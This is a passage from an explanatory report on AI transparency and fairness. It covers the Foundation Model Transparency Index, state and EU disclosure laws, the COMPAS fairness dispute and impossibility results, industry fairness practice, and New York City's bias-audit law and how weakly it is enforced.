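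The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The rise in 2024 shows that asking companies for information can lead them to publish more. Companies wrote their own reports for the first time that year, and on average they published new information on about 17 indicators. Some of it was easy to disclose, such as confirmation that they had not used human workers to create training data.

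The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the indicators changed. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones, reworked 36 and kept nine unchanged. Some became stricter; for example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in vague terms like "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the Index, and they averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only about 6 points on average, from 55 to 49, and the questions were harder. The 17-point fall therefore greatly overstates how much less those nine companies disclosed.

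Even so, some of the decline was real, because several companies stopped disclosing particular facts:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, withdrew its figures for the size of its training data and the energy used in training.
- Meta had described the categories of harmful behaviour it considered for its Llama 2 model in a technical report, but published no such report for Llama 4.
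- The system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 had explained how the company detected and punished misuse. The one for its later model o3 contained much less about this.

Companies were also less willing to take part. The Index team's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 74 percent of the companies it approached submitted reports in 2024, but only 30 percent did in 2025. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December, so there is no newer score to show whether the fall continued.

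The Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all received between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain nothing from a high one. A low score can hurt a company only if people notice it, and few people choose a chatbot by its transparency score.

### Why buyers learn more than the public

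Companies that sold mainly to other businesses scored much higher in 2025. The four such companies in the Index averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that served both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two that served mainly consumers.

The method could explain part of this gap, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, and all four business sellers wrote their own. But the three other companies that did so (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged only 36, so the method does not explain most of the gap. The comparison still covers very few companies. Among the business sellers, IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 and Amazon 39, slightly less than Google. One company declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency did not suit a firm that sells to enterprises.

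The CallSort example nevertheless shows the incentive. A pharmacy chain that is about to sign a large contract can ask Calder for results by age and language, and take its business elsewhere if Calder refuses. It can promise to keep the results confidential, test CallSort on its own recordings, and demand compensation in the contract if the figures prove false. It has good reason to do this because customers will blame the pharmacy when the system fails. An older caller whose urgent call waits in the queue can do none of this and may not know that CallSort exists.

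Interviews with developers support this account. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers gave low priority to disclosing information such as data sources and the labour behind content moderation unless doing so helped sell the product or met a legal requirement. Developers' own reporting on bias and environmental impact was sparse and had declined over time. Outside researchers tested models for bias more thoroughly, but some information was available only from the developers.

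Buyers do not always get the documentation they need. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, notes that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risks from the provider to the institution adopting the model. The benchmark scores models' documentation against the requirements of an EU code of practice, so public bodies can compare providers before they buy.

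A buyer's questions also protect other people only as far as the buyer shares their interests. The pharmacy chain might be satisfied with 3.5 percent. Even if it obtained the 40 percent figure under a confidentiality agreement, it could still go ahead, and its callers would not know the figure.

Private disclosure of this kind is becoming more common under both voluntary commitments and recent laws, according to the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) from the non-profit Partnership on AI. The report's two researchers reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 providers. Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists the providers, which include most of the large American developers as well as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

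The report is a useful check on the Index because it covers what companies published about the effects of their models after release. The public had more information than ever about how people use AI and which jobs it might affect, but still could not tell how common harms and serious incidents were. Partnership on AI rated the leading companies' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate, and the other companies' progress as limited. Providers reported child sexual abuse material, as US law requires online services to do when they find it, but how often people misused the models in other ways remained unknown.

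### Developers' reasons for withholding

Developers cite competition, security and legal exposure as their main reasons for withholding information. Google told the Index team that figures for the computing power used in training could, together with other details, help competitors work out its methods. It also argued that information about training data could help attackers tamper with that data, and that technical details could help them reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic described the missing information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators.

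Disclosure also carries legal risk. Copyright holders have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing a list of data sources could help future plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues add that publishing a model's risks could make lawsuits from harmed customers more likely.

These arguments are strongest for the details of how a company built its model. IBM earned every point for disclosing its data, computing power and other resources, which shows that a company can disclose these details. But IBM's model was small, and IBM estimated that it cost about $10 million. A company at the technical frontier has more to lose by revealing its methods.

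The arguments are weaker for test results. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier model developers rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. Trade secrets can't easily explain this difference, since a score for dangerous behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal more about a company's methods than a score for mathematics. One would expect this difference if companies publish the numbers that help sales.

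No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, either. A model trained on the test questions gets an inflated score, so disclosing the overlap could make a company's advertised results look less impressive.

Security concerns prevented less disclosure than companies' general statements suggest. Eight of the 13, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their models from theft, even though secrecy might seem especially justified there. Some did so only after the Index asked.

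The remaining problem is largely institutional by section 1's perfect-tool standard. A free template that filled itself in correctly would remove the 40 minutes of writing and much of the testing cost, and many small developers would probably publish fuller cards. The template would not stop Calder from deleting a damaging result or make a lawsuit less likely.

### From voluntary cards to legal duties

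California was the first US state to require some of this disclosure from the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

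SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report, which makes something like a system card compulsory. The law protects employees who report safety violations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

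Those incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a summary for the California Legislature. The government therefore learns about incidents that a company would not have announced, but the public may not. Partnership on AI was concerned about this pattern, but a quick confidential report can be more useful in an emergency than a careful public one.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted that New York's legislature had already passed a similar measure when California enacted its disclosure law. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the resulting law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million.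 For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so damage to its reputation may matter more than the fine.

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026 and also due to take effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A mid-2025 draft of California's SB 53, summarised for the State Assembly, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits.

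An audit can catch failures that a duty to publish leaves hidden. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons. Anyone can check that the framework is on the company's website, but only someone with access to internal records can find out whether the company ran the tests, whether it did so before release, and whether its report left out a bad result. An auditor who saw Calder's full test data would notice the missing 40 percent, which a reader of the card could not detect.

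How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor has to check. California's draft would have measured companies against their own safety protocols, so a company could pass by writing a weak protocol and following it, while one with an ambitious protocol would be more likely to fail. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that pays them and can replace them the next year.

The EU's AI Act is a more direct test of whether law can make developers more open. It requires them to publish a summary of the data used to train their general-purpose models, and since August 2, 2026, it has allowed fines for those that don't. Training data has been among the least transparent subjects in every edition of the Index. In 2025, companies earned only 15 percent of the available points for describing their data's size, composition and accessibility. Wan and colleagues predicted that the requirement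 would raise scores from 2026 on. One of the Index's leaders helped write the EU's code of practice for these models, so he is not a neutral forecaster, but the prediction is easy to check. If scores rise for training data but stay low for subjects without a legal requirement, the law will be the most likely reason.

None of the three state laws would require Calder to publish its results by group. They apply to large developers of frontier models and focus on catastrophic risks, so they don't cover a small company with a faulty call-sorting program. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card largely to reveal everyday failures like this, which affect some groups more than others. For most models, disclosing such failures is still voluntary.

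## Why did debiasing methods not settle disputes about discrimination?

Debiasing methods did not settle disputes about discrimination because people disagreed about how to measure fairness, and a method can only meet the measure it is given. In 2016 and 2017, researchers proved that several reasonable measures usually conflict, so no better method could have satisfied everyone. Many companies also had little reason to use the methods. Technical changes worked best where people already agreed on what counted as an error.

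### Three places to remove bias

A developer whose system treats two groups differently can change the training data, the learning objective or the decision threshold. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a free IBM toolkit, lists nine methods across these three categories.

Take a program that learns to recommend job applicants from a company's past decisions. The company hired 30 of the 50 men who applied and 10 of the 50 women. One way to correct the training data is reweighing, which makes some past cases count for more than others until hiring no longer depends on sex:

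| Past applicants | Actual number | Number if hiring were unrelated to sex | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Men, rejected | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Women, hired | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Women, rejected | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

Each weight is the third column divided by the second. The program then learns from data in which 40 percent of each sex got the job.

A developer can change the learning objective through adversarial debiasing. A second model learns to predict each applicant's sex from the first model's predictions. Training rewards the first model for accurate predictions and for increasing the second model's errors.

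The third method leaves the trained program alone and changes the score an applicant needs. Suppose 75 percent of the men who would do the job well score above the cut-off, but only 60 percent of the women who would do it well do so. The developer can lower the women's cut-off until 75 percent of those women pass too. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) called this standard "equal opportunity" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They also showed how to match the two groups' error rates among people who would do the job badly, although that can mean deciding some cases partly at random. Their method needs only each person's score, group and true outcome.

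Researchers have since published many methods more elaborate than adjusting thresholds, assuming that something so simple must be inferior. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) tested this assumption on thousands of models and found that none of the newer methods it could evaluate beat adjusting the thresholds. So a good technique for equalising error rates has existed since 2016.

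However, the example methods have different targets. Reweighing aims for equal hiring rates across groups, while Hardt and colleagues wanted equal rates among people who would do the job well. They criticised the first target because a company could meet it by hiring qualified men and unqualified women in equal proportions. That target would also rule out a perfect predictor whenever the share of people who would do the job well differed between groups. A developer therefore has to decide what "unbiased" means before choosing a method.

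### What each side measured in the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. Its vendor, Northpointe, denied this.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the test. Reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score of 5 or more as a warning of higher risk. The results below come from their counts:

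| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe pointed to the last row. Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores were about equally likely to reoffend.

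ProPublica and Northpointe were each right about their own measure. ProPublica started from the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and found that COMPAS had flagged 805 of them. Northpointe's measure is the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, which for Black defendants was 1,369 of 2,174. The first calculation matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended, and the second to a judge who has to interpret a score. ProPublica made much the same point in its reply to Northpointe, noting that the program's customers were mainly judges.

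Critics also questioned ProPublica's data and its cut-off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error would lower the figures in the last row of the table, but it hardly changes the error rates behind ProPublica's charge. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova used the same data to show that a higher cut-off would not have removed the disparity either.

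### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova explained the dispute with one equation. It uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

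In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so the number of wrong flags is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a program has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B.

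| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and are flagged | 325 | 195 |
| All flagged | 542 | 325 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 217 | 130 |
| False positive rate | 217/500 = 43% | 130/700 = 19% |

The program catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. Yet a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group, solely because the groups reoffend at different rates.

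Engineers could close the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica objected to by lowering group B's threshold until its rate was also 43 percent. The program would then wrongly flag about 303 people in group B. Even if it also correctly flagged all 300 reoffenders there, fewer than half of its warnings would be right, compared with 60 percent in group A, so it would fail Northpointe's measure. A judge who treated warnings about the two groups alike would be too harsh on group B.

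The same arithmetic explains most of the racial gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. If the program's overall positive predictive value of 61 percent and false negative rate of 37 percent had applied to both races, the actual base rates would have produced false positive rates of about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The actual false positive rates were 45 and 23 percent.

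*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves. It considered three conditions: a given score means the same risk in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and non-reoffenders do too. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those cases is close to true. The proof does not depend on who or what produces the scores, so replacing the program with a panel of judges would not avoid the conflict.

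Both exceptions follow from Chouldechova's equation. If *p* is the same in both groups, equal PPVs and FNRs give equal FPRs. If prediction is perfect, PPV is 1 and the FPR is zero in both groups.

Later work has found conditions under which some fairness criteria can be met together. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proved that scores with the same meaning in each group can sometimes give equal error rates at a shared cut-off. The PPVs can still differ, consistent with Chouldechova's result, because the people flagged in one group may have more very high scores than those flagged in the other. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who change their behaviour in response to how the system classifies them. In this model, changing the stakes of a classification can remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal PPVs. But only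 a court or a legislature, not a software developer, can change the stakes of a bail hearing.

### Who gets to choose the measure?

Someone with authority over the decision has to choose the measure because errors harm different people under each one. A wrongly flagged defendant may wait in jail for a trial, while a missed reoffender may harm somebody. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive. Data can inform that ratio, but it also depends on how much weight a community gives to a person's freedom.

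The right choice also varies with the setting. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares a court with a program that screens résumés. In hiring, a false positive gives the employer one unnecessary interview, but a false negative ends a candidate's chances. The researchers would worry more about false positives in a court, because those keep people locked up. Other people could reasonably disagree, and the researchers argue that no calculation can show who is right.

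Northpointe could choose a measure for its product, but it had an interest in pleasing the judges and counties that used it. ProPublica could argue for another measure but could not make a court use it. A legislature or a court can impose one on everybody involved and be held responsible for the result. This would not make the losing side agree, but engineers would know what to build and auditors would know what to check. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that the people a system affects should take part in such choices.

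Whoever chooses a fairness measure also has to decide how far to trust the base rates. ProPublica and Northpointe both defined reoffending through arrests. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, the base rates of 51 and 39 percent partly reflect that difference in policing. A program could then satisfy all of these measures on the recorded data and still be unfair.

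This part of the problem is institutional by the perfect-tool standard in section 1. A free and flawless debiasing tool would immediately meet any achievable fairness measure, but the two sides would still want different measures. A flawless predictor would end the conflict, but nobody knows how to build one, and prediction is a different task from debiasing.

### Five abstraction traps

Selbst and colleagues thought that the trouble went beyond choosing a measure. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. The researchers described five "traps" that follow from this habit when the goal is fairness:

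- **Framing trap:** leaving out part of the system that produces the result. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 30 percent of the people who would not reoffend in each of two groups. If judges detain everyone it flags in one group but release half of those in the other, the rates of wrongful detention are 30 and 15 percent, whatever the developer guaranteed.
- **Portability trap:** reusing a tool where its assumptions fail. A definition of fairness that suits a hiring program may not suit a court, and one that suits a court in one county may not suit the next.
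- **Formalism trap:** treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. US regulators compare groups' hiring rates using an 80 percent guideline, which some researchers turned into a definition of bias. In law it is only a first step. The employer can then defend its test as necessary for the job, and the applicant can point to a less discriminatory alternative.
- **Ripple effect trap:** ignoring how a tool changes the people around it. A judge who sees a risk score at every sentencing may come to give more weight to danger and less to rehabilitation, which has no score.
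- **Solutionism trap:** never asking whether to build the tool. If defendants miss hearings because they are poor, a bus ticket might do more good than a better prediction of who will stay away.

The paper supports these claims with arguments and examples, and does not measure how often each trap occurs. Developers could avoid some of the traps with better engineering, such as testing a tool with the judges who will use it. The formalism trap is harder to avoid because a program has to use some formula, and people can keep disputing whether it is the right one.

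### What stopped practitioners from using the tools

Even teams that could have picked a measure often lacked both the data and the support to act on it. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from ten major companies and surveyed 267 more. Only 21 percent of survey respondents said their team gave fairness high priority, and 36 percent said it gave it none. Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward the work, and many did it on their own time. The interviewees were probably more committed than most practitioners, since the researchers had looked for teams whose products had already attracted bad press.

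Some of the obstacles were technical, and better tools would have helped the people who faced them. Most methods require data on each person's race or sex, which companies often do not record. One hiring team built a tool to guess race and sex from names and internet addresses, then decided against using it. Existing measures also suited yes-or-no decisions better than chatbots or web search. Researchers mostly took the training data as given, but 73 percent of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a problem had collected more data.

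Commercial priorities affected even what teams chose to test. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) studied 33 practitioners at three technology companies who were planning to compare their systems' performance across groups. The teams struggled to choose groups and measures, and business pressures led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups.

Newer studies describe much the same situation. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found that practitioners rarely used the published tools in everyday testing. According to *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), bias testing was usually informal and depended on whether an employee took an interest in it. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), six interviewees treated fairness as negotiable and four as a core value. These are small studies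 of different people, so they cannot show whether practice has improved since 2018.

The research review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) found that use of the tools seems to be growing, but that many users do not understand how the measures differ. In a 2023 study it cites, practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit, then picked which ones to use to justify their model. This is easy because the measures conflict. A vendor in Northpointe's position can truthfully report that its program passed a recognised fairness test.

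US lenders are the main exception to this pattern of voluntary, occasional testing. The law has barred them from discriminating for nearly 50 years, and regulators regularly examine them without waiting for a complaint. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. All the interviewees at lenders covered by the law described a dedicated team for preventing discrimination. One said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and worried more about examinations than lawsuits. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had seen no regular testing there and did not expect any unless the law required it.

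US law led lenders to test their models for discrimination, but it also discouraged some of the best debiasing methods. It forbids lenders to base decisions on race, and many fear that using racial data to correct a model would break this rule. Several lenders kept such data away from the people who built their models. One engineer described colleagues who had to change a model after a bad test result they weren't allowed to see. Most lenders mainly removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few trained thousands of alternative models and chose the least discriminatory one that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the original.

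Executives could still reject the fairer model. Some modelling teams refused to accept any loss of performance, although one interviewee complained that lenders let models get 2.5 or 5 percent worse with age before retraining them. Regulators could have decided for the whole industry how much performance a lender should give up, and some interviewees wanted them to set a number. The regulators never did, so people argued over it within each company.

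Black and colleagues relied on interviews, so they cannot show how far the testing reduced discrimination. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the regulators, removed liability for unintended disparities from its main rule on credit discrimination. This change may soon provide better evidence of why lenders tested. If they now test less with the same tools, the examinations had probably kept them testing.

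### Where technical changes worked

Technical changes have sometimes greatly reduced a disparity. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The program predicted future medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

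The researchers told the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data. The two then worked together on a version that predicted health as well as cost. In tests, this version cut bias by 84 percent, measured as the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score.

The original program was fair by one measure, because patients of both races with the same score had about the same future costs. COMPAS's vendor had made a similar defence. The defence was weak here because the extra care was meant for sick patients, and cost was only a convenient substitute for sickness. Correcting the prediction target also made the program better at what hospitals wanted it to do, and the manufacturer could make the change alone.

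Face analysis is the other well-known success. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, whose trouble with face recognition came up in section 5, and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, but never more than 0.8 percent of the time about lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named:

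| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies could improve their results for darker-skinned women without making them worse for anyone else. The audit checked each guess against a label that the companies did not dispute. The best systems were also approaching perfect prediction, which is one of the two exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof because every group has the same error rate when there are no errors.

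Publicity probably also mattered. Amazon and Kairos could have drawn on much the same published research as the companies named in the first audit, yet their systems still made many of the errors that audit had exposed. There are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so the comparison cannot prove that being named caused the other companies to improve. But a company that sells face analysis has an obvious reason to fix an embarrassing error that its competitors have already fixed.

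Lower error rates did not settle whether police should use face recognition at all, because a system that identifies everyone equally well does not address objections to constant identification by the police. Andrus and colleagues note that fairness researchers have become more open to the view that some uses of technology, including police face recognition, do not call for a technical remedy.

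## Why did a law requiring bias audits produce so few?

New York City's Local Law 144 produced few bias audits because employers decided for themselves whether it covered them, and the city rarely checked. The agency in charge mostly waited for complaints from job applicants, who usually cannot see the software used to evaluate them. The city required employers to test their software but set up hardly any of the routine examinations that US lenders face (see section 6).

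The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool for jobs in the city has three duties:

- Every year, it must have an independent auditor, with no financial stake in the result, measure the tool's bias.
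- It must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- It must tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool assesses.

The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

### What the audit measures

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a program decides which of 1,000 applicants get an interview:

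| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 140 | 28% | 28/40 = 0.70 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because small numbers give unreliable rates. If 15 of the 1,000 applicants were Native American and the program rejected them all, the audit would not have to show it.

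Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no passing score. An employer that posts 0.70 has complied and can keep using the program. The city chose a measure without deciding how much inequality was too much, which let it avoid part of the dispute in section 6. It relied on applicants to avoid employers with bad results, and on employers to look for fairer software before publishing their figures.

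The program in the example would have had to select 160 women to reach a ratio of 0.8, the federal guideline mentioned in section 6.

### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the documents of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They looked at company websites and at profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed, but did not apply for jobs.

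| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Even those documents were hard to find, because employers put them in page footers, in FAQs or among privacy notices and diversity reports. Fewer than a third of the documents that students flagged as possible audits were audits. One employer posted a real audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered by the law.

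The search took place only four months after the law took effect, when auditing hiring software was a new trade. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only to people who had applied. More audits appeared later, but only 116 were publicly known by early November 2024.

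### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Employers may have done few audits without breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the software as well as on what the software does.

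Suppose two employers rent the same résumé-scoring program. The first bases 40 percent of its decision on the score, 35 percent on an interview and 25 percent on experience. The law applies because the score is the largest factor. The second gives the score 35 percent and the interview 40 percent, so it needs no audit, even though the score still affects who gets hired. Few employers weigh these factors so precisely, and applicants have no way to learn the weights.

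Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance": an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, which differ a good deal in law:

| Why the search found nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
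| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done and kept the result private | Yes |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Perhaps, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers could therefore report how many employers had shown that they complied, but not how many had failed to comply. They also asked the employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some of those 23 were surely right. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit, whether or not it makes hiring fairer.

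### Why an employer might hide an audit

Publishing a bad result can cost an employer more than breaking the law. Local Law 144 sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. If a missing audit counts as one violation a day, an employer can owe at most $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500). But if the employer posts an impact ratio of 0.70, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it as evidence in a discrimination suit.

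Suppose posting the ratio raises an employer's chance of losing a $3 million discrimination case by one percentage point. The expected cost is $30,000, so hiding the audit is cheaper unless the chance of paying the maximum fine is above about 5.5 percent. An employer in New York could reasonably have assumed that chance was far lower.

The published audits fit this account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that standard. These findings are not directly comparable, because one audit contains dozens of ratios and a tool falls short if any of them is low. But several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken its audit down before the students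 began their search, and an archived copy showed two ratios below 0.8. The employer may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

Federal policy has since changed this calculation. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) describes the Trump administration as attacking the part of civil rights law that covers practices with unequal effects. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, and is defending an approach the commission took under her. If federal enforcement weakens, employers risk less by publishing a bad ratio, but they also have less reason to fix it, because Local Law 144 relied on other laws to make them do so.

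### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published Report 2024-N-6 on the enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

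DCWP had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by making 12 calls to 311, the city's information line, which routed only three correctly. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither.

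Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed those 32 companies as employers known to have published audits. DCWP was therefore checking the companies that had most visibly tried to comply. The one problem it found and the 17 the Comptroller found all concern the quality of existing audits, so neither count covers the far larger number of employers that had posted nothing.

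In its response, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because the law makes non-compliance hard to detect and the agency had hardly looked. DCWP also said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, which is a more plausible explanation.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to explain how to file a complaint, train its staff, track cases, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and sometimes interview employers or ask them to demonstrate a tool. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had flagged. The accepted changes should improve what happens after somebody complains, but the rejected ones would have done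 more to find employers nobody complains about.

### Did enforcement rise in 2026?

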